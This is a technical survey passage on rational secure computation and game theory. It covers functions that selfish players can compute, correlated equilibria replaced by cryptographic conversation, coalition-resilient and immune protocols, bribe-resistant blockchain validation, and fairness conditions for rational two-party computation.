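| Privacy above correctness, and correctness above exclusivity | Those that also never let one player deduce another's input with certainty |
| Voyeurism first, correctness second | Those that are neither reversible nor dominated and from which each player expects to learn equally much about the others with either input |

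Majority voting among three people fails the privacy condition. If Bob voted 0 and the majority is 1, he knows that both of the others voted 1. With five voters, he can no longer be certain of any other person's vote.

He can still make a better guess than before, and some players may mind that too. McGrew and colleagues found functions that reveal nothing about any other single player's bit. One of them takes seven fair bits and returns 1 if the number of zeros is 1, 2, 4 or 5. Whatever bits Alice and Bob hold, 21 of the 32 combinations of the other five bits give 1, so Bob learns nothing about Alice's bit from the result and his own bit. This is a strange function to want to compute, and few useful functions are likely to meet such a strict condition.

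Using a different protocol cannot get around these limits, because if any protocol lets all players work out the correct value in equilibrium, so does the simple one in which they report their true inputs to a trusted party and believe its answer.

Katz considers the focus on non-cooperatively computable functions needlessly restrictive. Players who would misreport their inputs to a trusted party can do the same in a protocol. Katz proposes to start from any equilibrium of the game with the trusted party, including one in which players change their inputs, and to require that the protocol preserve that equilibrium and its payoffs. This approach suits an auction where bidders habitually bid less than the item is worth to them and the seller only wants to replace the auctioneer, but it does not help Bob and Carol learn the exclusive-or.

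### From shares to functions

If a function passes the test, the players still need a protocol to replace the trusted party. The standard protocols achieve a plain Nash equilibrium, but they end with everyone broadcasting shares of the output, and staying silent weakly dominates broadcasting, as in secret sharing. Halpern and Teague also extended their theorem about known time limits to the computation of any non-constant function.

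Their solution keeps all but the last step of a protocol by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in which the players carry out the whole computation on shares. In the last step, the players run the coin-tossing protocol for secret sharing instead of broadcasting their shares of the output, and a secure computation issues new shares for each attempt. Players also attach a zero-knowledge proof to each message, which replaces the dealer's signatures and convinces the others that the message follows the protocol without revealing anything else.

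Halpern and Teague prove that this works for three or more players and any non-cooperatively computable function of bits, in constant expected time. They assume that some one-to-one functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, that utility depends only on who ends up with which information, and that information which benefits one player harms the others. As in secret sharing, the designer must know enough about the utilities to set the coins, and all players must broadcast at the same time.

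Gordon and Katz's fake secrets can replace the coins. Dodis and Rabin explain that any secret-sharing protocol that survives iterated deletion repairs the whole computation. The fake is now a value that cannot be an output. This also works for two players if the function is suitable, such as one that outputs whether Alice and Bob hold the same number from 0 to 9. If all numbers are equally likely and Alice lies about hers, she has a one in ten chance of being the only one with the right answer and a one in ten chance of getting the wrong answer. If her utility is 5 when only she has the right answer, 3 when both do, and 0 when she is wrong, lying earns her 2.9 on average and telling the truth earns her 3.

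Cryptographers can securely compute functions such as the exclusive-or among honest and malicious parties, but giving a rational account of that computation is still an open problem.

### Advice from a mediator

A trusted party can also give players advice about how to play a game. In the game of chicken, Alice and Bob each choose whether to yield or dare:

| | Bob yields | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
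| **Alice yields** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Alice dares** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player dares and the other yields. In the third, each player dares or yields with equal probability, and each gets 2.5 on average. They can raise this average to 3 by tossing a coin in public to decide who dares.

A mediator can improve on this by choosing among three outcomes with equal probability: both yield, only Alice dares, or only Bob dares. The mediator privately tells each player only their own move. If Alice hears "dare", she knows that Bob will yield, and she gets 5, the most the game offers. If she hears "yield", Bob is equally likely to yield or dare, so she expects 2.5 whether she yields or dares. She has no reason to disobey, and neither does Bob. On average they get $(4+5+1)/3$, or about 3.33 each.

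Aumann introduced the name correlated equilibrium for such a plan. A probability distribution over combinations of moves is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$, every piece of advice $a_i$ that the player might receive and every alternative $a_i'$,

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \mid a_i] \le \mathbb{E}[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \mid a_i],$$

where $a_{-i}$ is the advice to the others, which they follow. The advice has to be private. If Alice knew that the mediator had told both of them to yield, she would dare.

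When Alice is told to yield, yielding and daring are equally good for her, so the slightest suspicion that Bob is more likely to yield than the advice implies would make her dare. The mediator can break this tie by telling both players to yield only 30% of the time and dividing the remaining probability equally between the other two outcomes. Each player then does strictly better by following the advice, and the average payoff falls only to 3.3.

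Mediators can also do harm. If the three outcomes include both players daring instead of both yielding, following the advice is still an equilibrium, but the players average only 2 each.

### Computing the advice jointly

Barany proved that talking before a game cannot give two players with unlimited computing power average payoffs beyond those of a public lottery over Nash equilibria. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000), showed that two players with limited computing power can replace the mediator with conversation before the game. They can get the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium in a computational Nash equilibrium of the game that includes this conversation.

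For chicken, the conversation goes as follows:

1. Alice writes down the three pairs of moves, shuffles them, encrypts each move separately and sends Bob the list.
2. Bob picks a pair at random. He re-encrypts Alice's move from that pair, so that it looks new to her, and sends it back.
3. Alice decrypts it and learns her own move, but not which pair it came from.
4. Alice reveals all of Bob's moves in the shuffled order, along with the random numbers she used to encrypt them. Bob reads off his own move and checks it against the encrypted list.

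Bob sees "yield" twice and "dare" once, as he already knew he would. If his own move is "yield", he can't tell which of the two pairs he picked, so he doesn't know whether Alice will dare. Zero-knowledge proofs stop Alice from encrypting a false list and stop Bob from returning something that was not on the list he received. The whole exchange takes five messages.

Alice learns her advice first and could stop before the fourth step, but the two would still have to play chicken. Dodis and colleagues have Bob respond with the move, or random mixture of moves, that limits Alice to the lowest payoff he can force on her. In chicken, that move is to dare, which leaves her with at most 1. If she continues, she can expect 2.5 when her advice is "yield" and 5 when it is "dare".

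Quitting never pays in any other game either. Let $v$ be the lowest payoff that Bob can force on Alice, and suppose she has received the advice $a$. If she continues, Bob's move follows some distribution $s_a$, and $a$ is a best response to it because the advice comes from a correlated equilibrium. Her expected payoff is therefore

$$\max_{a'} u(a', s_a) \ge \min_{s}\max_{a'} u(a', s) = v.$$

If she quits, Bob chooses the distribution worst for her, and she gets at most $v$. Katz thought the original analysis covered only a player who always quits or never does, but this inequality holds for each piece of advice separately.

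A milder response would not be enough. Dodis and Rabin consider the case where Bob, left without advice, yields with his usual probability of two thirds. Alice could then quit whenever she heard "yield" and dare instead, raising her average payoff in those cases from 2.5 to 3.33.

The punishment can be an empty threat, as Dodis and colleagues acknowledge. It is credible in chicken, because if Bob dares and Alice yields, neither wants to switch. But suppose Bob had a third move that gave both players −10 whatever Alice did. That move would be the harshest punishment, but Bob would not want to use it once Alice had quit. Gradwohl and colleagues' threat-free protocol punishes the quitter with the quitter's worst Nash equilibrium. This punishment excludes correlated equilibria that give a player less than their worst Nash equilibrium, but still allows the plan for chicken. The full protocol does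 not cover that plan, however, because both players yielding is not a Nash equilibrium.

The method works only if the players still have a game to play after the protocol. When they only want the value of a function, someone who quits after learning the output may have nothing more to lose. The method also requires Bob to know Alice's payoffs and who quit. In a group of three or more, a player may be able to stop the protocol without being identified, and punishing one player may benefit an accomplice.

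### Envelopes and a ballot box

Dodis and colleagues guarantee one equilibrium with the right payoffs, but letting the players talk to each other may create others. Izmalkov, Micali and Lepinski give an example in *Rational Secure Computation and Ideal Mechanism Design* (2005). Alice is equally likely to be one of two types, and only she knows which. If she is the first type, both players get 2 when she chooses Up and Bob chooses Left. If she is the second, both get 1 when she chooses Down and Bob chooses Right. Otherwise, both get 0. If the two can communicate only with a mediator, in Bob's best equilibrium he always chooses Left and gets 1 on average. If Alice can signal her type to him, he gets 1.5 on average.

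Additional equilibria can be a problem for the game's designer, who may have chosen the game for the outcomes that its original equilibria produce. For example, bidders who can signal to each other may do well at the seller's expense. Forbidding certain words does not prevent this, because secure protocols require random choices and a player can hide a message in them.

Izmalkov and colleagues therefore allow each player only one action at every step after committing to an input, and a ballot box does the random shuffling. The players represent a bit by the order of the numbers in five sealed envelopes, which is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for 0 and 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 for 1. To prove that two sequences match without revealing the order, a player pairs up their corresponding envelopes, seals each pair in a larger envelope, shuffles the five pairs in the ballot box and opens them. If the two numbers in every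 pair agree, the sequences are the same.

The players can also compute with these rearrangements. To find the AND of two bits, they use a different rearrangement to represent a 1 in each bit. If $a$ and $b$ are the rearrangements representing the two bits, the product $aba^{-1}b^{-1}$ leaves the numbers in their original order if either bit is 0, and changes it if both are 1. At the end, all players swap envelopes simultaneously and open them, so nobody learns the output early.

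The resulting game has the same equilibria, payoffs and privacy as the game with the mediator. This holds for coalitions of any size and players with unlimited computing power, and the designer doesn't need to know anyone's utilities. But the result assumes that anyone who quits pays a substantial fine, which somebody must be able to collect. Lepinski and Micali's *The Security Power of the Ballot Box* (2005) had already shown that ballots and a ballot box are enough to compute any function securely, however many players collude. *Verifiably Secure Devices*, a later paper by Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali, applied the ballot-box model to correlated equilibrium.

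This approach requires the players to meet. Izmalkov and colleagues picture them sitting far apart around a large table, tossing envelopes to one another and keeping track of each one. Katz grants that secure envelopes may be reasonable in some settings, but sees no apparent way to realize them over the Internet without trusted parties. *Subcontracted Rational SFE* (Lepinski and Micali, 2005) reduces the players' part to sending envelopes to a referee, who then performs a series of actions that anyone can check. The referee needs no access to secrets, but distant players must still trust that nobody opened the envelopes on the way and that they are seeing what the referee really does. The guarantee against signalling is also of little use to players who can call each other before the game.

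## Coalitions and saboteurs among rational players

A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that nobody gains by deviating alone. Two players may still gain by deviating together, as Alice and Bob can when they pool their shares and leave Carol out. Other players may run faulty software or want something the designer never considered. The designer therefore has to decide how many colluders and how many saboteurs the protocol should withstand.

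### What counts as a gain for a coalition

Suppose Alice and Bob each get 3 by following a protocol, and they could deviate together in three ways:

| Payoffs to Alice and Bob | Does every member gain? | Does the sum rise? | Does any member gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7 and 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 and 1 | No | No | Yes |

Katz lists these three criteria, along with the option of giving each coalition its own utility function. Requiring every member to gain makes sense if each must agree to the plan. The sum matters if members can pay each other, since Alice could take the 7 and give Bob 3 of it. The last criterion suits an attacker who has taken over Bob's computer and does not care what happens to him.

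A protocol under which no coalition member can gain also meets the other two criteria, because the members cannot all gain, and their total payoff cannot rise, unless at least one of them gains. Katz also adopts this strict criterion, though the survey states the implication backwards.

Coalition members can also share what they know. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) show why this matters in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, with an example simplified here. Alice knows a random bit. Bob can pass, which gives them 1 each, or name the bit, which gives them 5 each if he is right and −5 each if he is wrong. A blind guess gives them 0 on average, so Bob passes. If Alice can tell him the bit, they both get 5. Under a definition that didn't let them talk, passing would wrongly count as safe against coalitions.

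### Resilience and immunity

A set of strategies $\sigma$ is k-resilient if no member of any coalition $C$ of up to $k$ players can gain, however the coalition deviates:

$$u_i(\tau_C, \sigma_{-C}) \le u_i(\sigma) \quad \text{for every } i \in C \text{ and every } \tau_C.$$

Abraham and colleagues introduced this definition in 2006. They call it "strong" resilience in their 2007 sequel, but the thresholds in that paper stay the same if a deviation counts only when every coalition member gains. With $k=1$, the definition is ordinary Nash equilibrium.

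Immunity concerns the players outside the deviating group. Strategies are t-immune if no set $T$ of up to $t$ players can make anyone else worse off, whatever they do:

$$u_i(\tau_T, \sigma_{-T}) \ge u_i(\sigma) \quad \text{for every } i \notin T \text{ and every } \tau_T.$$

Strategies are (k,t)-robust if they are t-immune and no coalition of up to k players can gain, even with the help of up to t others who behave arbitrarily. The 2006 paper's formula covers only the coalition's gains, and the sequel explicitly adds immunity.

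Making a protocol more resilient to coalitions can make it less immune to saboteurs. Suppose ten people need all ten shares to recover a secret. If real iterations are rare enough, Abraham and colleagues' secret-sharing protocol is 9-resilient, because even nine colluders need the tenth person's share. But a single saboteur who refuses to broadcast can stop everyone from learning the secret. If five shares were enough, one silent person couldn't stop the others from recovering the secret, but five colluders could recover it on their own.

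The designer has to choose $k$ and $t$. Abraham and colleagues think it is reasonable to limit $k$ because large coalitions are hard to coordinate, although this is less true of miners in one pool or copies of one AI model.

### How many players can replace a mediator

Abraham and colleagues ask when players can replace a mediator with conversation among themselves and keep the equilibrium (k,t)-robust. Some of their protocols need a punishment strategy, a way for the remaining players to leave any coalition of up to $k+t$ players worse off than if it had followed the protocol. In secret sharing, the punishment is to stop sending shares. With $n$ players who can all send each other private messages, the sequel gives these thresholds:

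| Players needed | Smallest group for $k=2$, $t=1$ | What else the protocol needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n > 3k+3t$ | 10 | Nothing | Exact, in a limited number of rounds |
| $n > 2k+3t$ | 8 | Known utilities and a punishment strategy | Exact, with no limit on the number of rounds |
| $n > 2k+2t$ | 7 | Known utilities and a broadcast channel | Approximate |
| $n > k+3t$ | 6 | Known utilities and cryptography | Approximate |
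| $n > k+t$ | 4 | Known utilities, cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys | Approximate |

"Approximate" means that a player can gain at most a small $\varepsilon$ by deviating. In the last two cases, the players don't need a punishment strategy, but without one the expected number of rounds grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

The first two thresholds already appear in the 2006 paper. For the third, that paper assumed cryptography, but the sequel needs only broadcast. The 2006 paper also set the threshold for cryptography with a punishment strategy at $n > k+2t$, without mentioning a directory of keys. That threshold would let four players tolerate one selfish player and one saboteur, but Abraham and colleagues later found that four players need the directory to do so.

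The 2006 paper only conjectured that smaller groups would fail. The sequel proves matching lower bounds. Each bound shows that some game with a mediator has an equilibrium that a smaller group cannot reproduce under the same conditions, though a smaller group may be enough for other games.

All these thresholds assume that messages arrive on time. If messages can take arbitrarily long, players can replace the mediator when $n > 4(k+t)$, and *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) proves that this bound is tight. For $k=2$ and $t=1$, that means at least 13 players instead of 10.

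### Why seven players can ignore two liars

The first threshold relies on the fact that true shares of a secret lie on a single low-degree polynomial. For example, among seven players, one may be selfish and another a saboteur, so $k=t=1$. The players carry out the mediator's computation on shares, using polynomials of degree two. The two deviators together hold only two shares, which reveal nothing about the secret.

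When the players reconstruct a result, up to two of the seven shares may be false, so at least five lie on the correct polynomial. A wrong polynomial can pass through at most two true shares, because any three determine the correct one. Even if it also passes through both false shares, it fits only four. The players can therefore recover the correct polynomial by finding the one that fits at least five shares. Since up to two liars cannot change the result, the designer does not need to know what any player wants.

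With six players, only four shares are certain to be true, and a wrong polynomial might also fit four. But if the saboteur lies alone, five shares still fit the correct polynomial. If no polynomial fits five, the selfish player must have lied too, and the others carry out the punishment. The punishment would hurt the selfish player, which is why the second threshold counts each colluder twice and each saboteur three times.

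### Why three players cannot have a deadline

Between the first two thresholds, the players can replace the mediator only if their conversation has no fixed time limit. Abraham and colleagues prove this with a game in which Alice, Bob and Carol each hold a share of a secret bit, and any two shares reveal it. The shares are unsigned, so the players can lie about them. At the end, each player names a bit. If all three are right, they get 1 each. Otherwise, anyone who is right gets 2 and anyone who is wrong gets −3.

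Suppose the three have a protocol that always ends by some fixed round. Consider the last round in which someone, say Alice, may still need a message to learn the secret. Carol follows the protocol until that round. Whatever she sends in that round, she will learn the secret from the messages she receives in it, so she can send what she would have sent if the secret were the other bit.

Alice gets conflicting accounts from Bob and Carol. She could get the same two accounts whichever of them is lying, so she cannot be sure of naming the right bit in both cases. At least one of Bob and Carol therefore has a lie that sometimes gives a payoff of 2 and never gives less than 1.

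A fourth player would solve the problem, because the three true shares would outnumber the false one. This theorem rules out every exact Nash equilibrium, but only for groups between the two thresholds, whereas Halpern and Teague's theorem about known time limits covers only strategies that survive iterated deletion.

### Selfish parties alongside malicious ones

Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos designed a protocol for rational parties who share a computation with an attacker. The attacker may control up to $\lceil n/2\rceil - 2$ of the $n$ parties. With ten parties, the attacker may control three, and any five shares recover the output. In each iteration, a secure computation issues shares of either the real output or a worthless value, with equal probability.

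If the attacker controlled four parties, they could give their shares to a rational party, who would add a fifth, learn the output and leave. This does not work if the attacker controls only three. Seven rational parties remain, and if one withholds a share, the other six still have enough. The designer therefore does not need to know how much anyone would value learning the output alone, which is also true of Asharov and Lindell's protocol for three or more players.

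To discourage side deals, rational parties also quit if they receive a private message, unless they know it came from the attacker. But this lets one malicious party make everyone quit, so the protocol is not even 1-immune, although the attacker learns nothing beyond the output.

Malicious parties can also lie about their inputs. Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos consider only functions whose value the attacker cannot change by lying. The attacker's inputs combined with one rational party's input must also reveal nothing about that value. They acknowledge that these conditions are restrictive. The conditions exclude an ordinary vote, but they can be met when the inputs are shares of a secret.

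Abraham and colleagues instead accept an output if it would be correct after changing at most $t$ of the inputs. This is reasonable for a median, because if one of 101 employees lies about their salary, the median moves by at most one place in the ranking. Abraham and colleagues also mention the mean, but a single false salary can move the mean by any amount unless the protocol limits the entries.

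### A backup service for selfish users

Some people do more than their own interests seem to require. Abraham and colleagues cite measurements of the file-sharing network Gnutella, where almost 70% of users shared nothing and the top 1% of sharing hosts provided nearly half of all responses. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) models such people as altruistic participants, who follow the protocol even when they would gain by deviating. Its other participants are Byzantine or rational.

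Aiyer and colleagues designed BAR-B, a backup service whose users store encrypted pieces of each other's files, to work without altruists. Every participant who is not Byzantine may be selfish, and at most $(n-2)/3$ of the $n$ participants may be Byzantine. Participants who collude count as Byzantine, so the model has no separate limit on selfish coalitions.

The computers keep identical copies of a log and take turns adding commands to it. Several rules make cheating unattractive:

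- If Bob's computer owes Alice's a message, hers ignores his until the message arrives.
- A computer that claims it never received a command must send a message as long as the longest possible command, so lying saves no bandwidth.
- A computer that agrees to store a piece of a file signs a receipt. If it later returns the wrong data, the receipt and the signed reply prove the misconduct, and the others expel it.

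Selfishness also raises the number of computers needed. Tolerating $f$ Byzantine computers normally takes $3f+1$ in total, but BAR-B needs $3f+2$. If a proposed command is late, its sender has an interest in how the others resolve the delay, so the protocol excludes the sender from that decision, leaving $3f+1$ computers to make it.

Aiyer and colleagues tested the service on eleven computers, with files encoded to survive the loss of three computers. Backing up 100 MB took 219 seconds and retrieving it took 90. Recovering the data after a disk failure took just under six minutes. Agreeing on one log entry took less than 60 milliseconds with five computers and about 175 with 23. An earlier system that was not designed to handle selfish participants took 15 milliseconds on less powerful hardware.

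This is fast enough for backups, but the experiments did not test whether selfish people would cooperate. Aiyer and colleagues instead rely on a proof that nobody gains by deviating alone. The proof assumes that rational users expect the worst from Byzantine ones and that the service's value to them far outweighs the burden of taking part.

### Validators who take bribes

Blockchains have revived interest in mixed populations. In many blockchains, validators put down a deposit and vote on which blocks of transactions to add. *CoBRA* (2025) proves that such voting protocols cannot work in general if more than a third of validators are rational or Byzantine and the network has no dependable limit on delays. Even with such a limit, they cannot work in general if that share exceeds two thirds. The paper's own protocol tolerates up to one third Byzantine and one third rational validators, with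 the rest honest.

Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo (2026), in *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty*, consider a system with no honest validators. Of $3f+1$ validators, $f$ are Byzantine and $2f+1$ are rational, and the rational ones may collude and take bribes. A block is final once $2f+1$ validators have signed it. Any two groups of that size share at least $f+1$ members, so two conflicting blocks can both become final only if at least one rational validator signs both and forfeits its deposit.

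The deposit may not deter this, because spending the same money twice can bring in more than the deposit. Avarikioti and colleagues therefore have the blockchain's users make the final check. A user forwards each signed block to computers that store the chain's history, waits for twice the maximum message delay, and accepts the block only if no conflicting one appears. At least one of these computers must be honest and always online, but nobody has to know which one. This ensures that no two honest users accept conflicting histories, whatever the validators do.

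An attacker can still bribe validators to leave transactions out. Suppose there are four validators, one of them malicious, and a block needs three signatures. The waiting transactions carry 30 in fees, which the signers share equally. If the attacker excludes transactions carrying 10 in fees, the block pays only 20, and each signer gets 20/3 instead of 10. The two rational signers lose 20/3 between them. The attacker also earns 20/3 by signing, so it can cover their loss exactly by giving them its share as a bribe.

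In general, an attacker who spends only these earnings can exclude less than a fraction

$$\rho = \frac{f^*}{2f+1}$$

of the available fees from each block, where $f^*$ is the number of malicious signers. Avarikioti and colleagues prove that this bound is tight. With 100 validators, 33 of them malicious, it comes to about 49%, and the attacker can repeat this in every block. Each further unit of excluded fees costs the attacker a unit of their own money. Users can get around the censorship by paying more, since a transaction with a high enough fee gets in within a limited number of blocks.

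## Fairness between two selfish parties

Cleve's theorem implies that two parties cannot compute every function fairly if one of them may be malicious, because whoever gets the answer first can quit. Rational secret sharing avoids this problem for one task, in which a dealer supplies the inputs. When the two parties supply their own inputs, self-interest can restore fairness for many more functions, but only if both would gain from using a trusted party.

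### Security properties as equilibria

*Towards a Game Theoretic View of Secure Computation* (Asharov, Canetti and Hazay, 2011) translates the usual security properties into statements about games. The two parties can make only fail-stop deviations, meaning that before sending each message, a party decides whether to continue or quit. If one quits, the other finds out, and both write down an output, which may be a guess. For each security property, there is a set of payoffs and inputs such that a protocol has the property exactly when never quitting is a computational Nash equilibrium.

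To test whether a protocol for the millionaires' problem preserves secrecy, suppose Bob has 7 million and Alice is equally likely to have 3 million or 5 million. The protocol should tell Bob only that he is richer. Alice loses 1 if he correctly guesses which fortune she has. If she refuses to start, he can only guess at random, so she loses 1/2 on average. Taking part is an equilibrium only if the protocol does not noticeably improve his guess. Asharov and colleagues prove that a correct protocol is secret in the usual cryptographic sense if and only if it passes this test for all such inputs and all efficient ways of guessing. They treat a leak as a loss for Alice rather than a gain for Bob because she needs a reason to protect her secret.

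For correctness, a party gets a payoff of 1 for a right output or for never starting the protocol, and 0 for a wrong output. A party therefore does better by never starting than by joining a protocol that sometimes gives wrong outputs.

Each party has two possible inputs, equally likely and known to both. Changing either party's input always changes the output, so neither party alone can guess the output with better than even odds. A party gets 1 if only they are right about the output, −1 if only the other is right, and 0 otherwise. The protocol is fair if neither party gains by quitting. Under this definition, both can learn about the output gradually, whereas the standard definition requires a point at which both go from knowing nothing about it to knowing everything.

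### Right no more than half the time

With these payoffs, Alice's average payoff is her chance of being right minus Bob's. Two parties who finish a correct protocol each get 0, so Alice gains by quitting whenever she is more likely than Bob to know the answer. Since the two take turns, no single message can raise either party's chance of being right by more than a negligible amount. Both chances start at one half and rise only negligibly over the whole protocol, because polynomially many negligible increases add up to a negligible increase.

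This is why Asharov and colleagues find that no fair protocol can give both parties the right answer noticeably more than half the time. Their theorem covers every function with suitable inputs, including exclusive-or and a simple swap of secrets, although later papers describe it as a result about one function.

They also show that one half is achievable. A secure computation tosses a coin to decide whether both parties get the right answer or both get the wrong one. If Alice sees her value first and quits, Bob guesses, and each is right half the time. Alice gains nothing by quitting, but the protocol gives neither party much, since its output is no more reliable than a guess made without it.

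### Nothing to gain from a trusted party

The following year, Groce and Katz, in *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, traced the negative result to the payoffs. They took the exclusive-or of two random bits and compared two sets of utilities:

| Outcome | Alice's payoff in the negative result | Alice's payoff after Groce and Katz's change |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 0 | 1/2 |
| Only Alice is right | 1 | 1 |
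| Only Bob is right | −1 | −1 |
| Both are wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Average if both guess | 0 | 1/8 |

If Alice and Bob both guess, the four outcomes are equally likely. With the original payoffs, guessing gives Alice 0 on average. A trusted party who tells both of them the answer also gives her 0. She has no reason to use even a perfectly fair trusted party, and if taking part involves any effort at all, she should stay at home. With the changed payoffs, the trusted party gives her 1/2 and guessing gives her

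$$\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot(-1)+\tfrac14\cdot 0=\tfrac18.$$

Under the original payoffs, one party's gain is always the other's loss. This makes them a good way to test whether a protocol favours one side, but a poor description of two people who want to know something. Groce and Katz acknowledge that the earlier paper aimed mainly to define security properties, not to get around Cleve's theorem.

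### The condition for a fair protocol

Groce and Katz start from a game with a trusted party. Each player sends their input or quits. If one quits, the trusted party tells neither player anything, and the other player outputs a guess drawn from a prescribed strategy that may depend on their own input. The setting is incentive compatible if, for some pair of guessing strategies, cooperating is strictly better than quitting for each player and each input they might hold.

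They prove that whenever this condition holds, the players can replace the trusted party with a protocol. Following the protocol is a computational Nash equilibrium, and both players get the right answer except with negligible probability. The function can give the two players different outputs, and their inputs can be correlated. The proof assumes only that general secure two-party computation without fairness exists. Izmalkov and colleagues had reached a similar result using envelopes and a ballot box, while this protocol uses ordinary messages.

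The prescribed guesses act as threats that a player might not want to carry out. Suppose Alice's bit is 1 seven times out of ten. If she quits, Bob's natural guess is that she holds 1. If she holds 0, she knows he will be wrong. Guessing his bit then gives her a payoff of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Her average of 1/2 is no worse than cooperating, so the condition fails. If Bob guesses at random instead, she averages only 1/8 by quitting, and the condition holds for both players. The theorem therefore needs Bob to make what looks like the worse guess. Groce and Katz compare these guesses to empty threats. Asharov and colleagues avoid the issue by treating the guess as a fixed part of the protocol, so a player chooses only whether to quit.

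### Hiding the round that matters

The protocol uses a secret real round, as in rational secret sharing:

1. Alice and Bob enter their inputs into a secure computation, which secretly picks a round $i^*$. Each round has probability $p$ of being $i^*$ if no earlier round was.
2. The computation prepares $n$ values for each player. Before round $i^*$, these come from the player's own guessing strategy. From round $i^*$ onward, they are all the true answer.
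3. It splits every value into two random-looking parts and gives each player one of them.
4. In each round, Bob sends his part of Alice's value, and then Alice sends her part of Bob's.
5. If one player quits, the other outputs the last value they obtained, or a fresh guess if they have none.

As in rational secret sharing, it does no harm if only one player gets the result of the secure computation. If someone quits before round $i^*$, the other player is left with a guess, just as in the game with the trusted party. The players don't need a signal that round $i^*$ has passed, since the true answer repeats until the end, but they do have to go through all $n$ rounds.

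Bob has no reason to quit, because Alice gets her value first in every round. Alice might quit after receiving a value that she hopes is real. In the exclusive-or example, true answers and guesses are both equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the value itself tells her nothing about whether the round is real. If the real round has not already passed, the chance that it has just arrived is $p$. Groce and Katz generously assume that quitting in the real round gives her the full payoff of 1. Quitting any earlier gives her 1/8. She should therefore continue if

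$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot\tfrac18<\tfrac12,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p<\tfrac37.$$

The actual limit for this example is higher. If Alice quits in the real round, Bob falls back on his old value, a guess that is right half the time. She then gets 1 or 1/2 with equal probability, or 3/4 on average. Replacing 1 with 3/4 in the inequality gives $p<3/5$. But a designer who stays below 3/7 doesn't need to work out how often Bob's old value is right.

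With $p=0.4$, the true answer arrives after 2.5 rounds on average. The chance that it doesn't arrive within 100 rounds is $0.6^{100}$, less than one in $10^{22}$, which is small enough to ignore in a computational Nash equilibrium. Groce and Katz leave stronger equilibrium requirements to later work.

Other functions need a smaller $p$, because a value can give the real round away. Suppose Alice and Bob want to know whether they hold the same number from 0 to 9. The sensible guess is always "different". But if all the fake values were "different", Alice would know that the first "same" was real. She could quit at once and leave Bob with the wrong answer. The guessing strategies must therefore produce every possible answer at least occasionally, and the proof shows that a designer can always mix in a few random guesses without breaking the condition. If $q$ is the smallest probability with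 which Alice's strategy produces any answer, the general rule is

$$p<q\cdot\frac{a-u^*}{b-u^*},$$

where $a$ is her payoff when both players are right, $b$ her payoff when only she is right, and $u^*$ the most she can expect from quitting in the game with the trusted party. For the exclusive-or, $q$ is 1/2 and the rule gives $p<3/14$, which is stricter than that example requires.

### Players who can change their inputs

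If the players can do more than quit, the secure computation must attach an authentication tag to every part, so that sending an altered part counts as quitting. The condition also becomes stricter, because cooperating must be strictly better than giving the trusted party a false input. With these changes, Groce and Katz prove the same theorem for players who may deviate in any way.

Their own example no longer qualifies, because Alice can raise her payoff from 1/2 to 1 by telling the lie that Halpern and Teague described for the exclusive-or. Changing the payoff values cannot fix this as long as she most wants to be the only one who is right.

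Comparing two numbers from 0 to 9 does qualify if all the numbers are equally likely and the utilities are 5, 3 and 0, as before. Lying already lowered Alice's average utility slightly in that example, and quitting lowers it more. If she quits and both players then guess "different", she gets 2.7 on average instead of 3.

Groce and Katz conjecture that their condition is close to necessary. They expect that if a function has a protocol that is fair for rational players who may deviate in any way, then either the setting meets the condition or the function already has a completely fair protocol of the kind Gordon and colleagues found.

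### More than two players

Beimel, Groce, Katz and Orlov extended the theorem to larger groups. In *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, a lecture on their work, Prakash (2023) explains that cooperating with the trusted party must be strictly better than deviating for every coalition of up to $t$ players. The protocol is then a computational Nash equilibrium against such coalitions. The protocol splits each value among all the players, so nobody can read a value unless everyone contributes. Signatures on the shares protect against players who alter them.

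The extension matters when half or more of the players might collude, because ordinary secure computation already provides fairness against smaller coalitions. In the extension, a coalition's payoff is the sum of its members' utilities.

### A player who already knows the answer

Maitra and Pal (2016), in *On the Fairness of Groce–Katz’s Protocol for Rational Players*, asked whether a designer can always make a setting incentive compatible by adjusting the utilities. They found that this is impossible for some functions. One is the millionaires' problem, which Shoham and Tennenholtz's test also excludes because one player's fortune can determine the answer. If Alice has the smallest possible fortune and quits, she is certain to be right and Bob may be wrong, so she does at least as well as she would by cooperating.

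Their other example is a function with three possible inputs for Alice and two for Bob. With two of her inputs it behaves like an exclusive-or, but with the third the answer is always 1. If she holds the third input and quits, Bob's prescribed guess is right two thirds of the time. With payoffs of 1/2 when both are right and 1 when only she is, quitting gives her

$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot 1=\tfrac23,$$

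which is better than the 1/2 she gets by cooperating.

Gordon and colleagues had shown that both functions have completely fair protocols in the standard model. In an earlier paper, *Revisiting Secure Two-Party Computation with Rational Players* (2015), Maitra, Paul and Pal argued that those protocols are fair only for parties who are not rational, and designed replacements that are strict Nash equilibria in games of complete information. But Groce and Katz's condition has to hold for each input that a player may privately hold, which is a problem when a player already knows the answer.

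The criticism shows how much the incentive condition excludes, but it does not refute the theorem, which applies only when the condition holds. The criticism also applies more widely than Maitra and Pal claim. They assume particular guesses and input distributions, but in the millionaires' problem a player with the smallest possible fortune knows the answer, whatever the other possible fortunes are and however the other player guesses. A better protocol would not help, because this player has no reason to consult even a trusted party. Groce and Katz had already noted that, for the same reason, a completely fair protocol need not be fair for rational players.

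### Tossing a coin

Two players who want opposite results from a coin toss don't need a hidden round. In Blum's coin-flipping protocol, anyone who quits or fails to open their commitment loses, so a player who knows they will lose gains nothing by refusing to open it.

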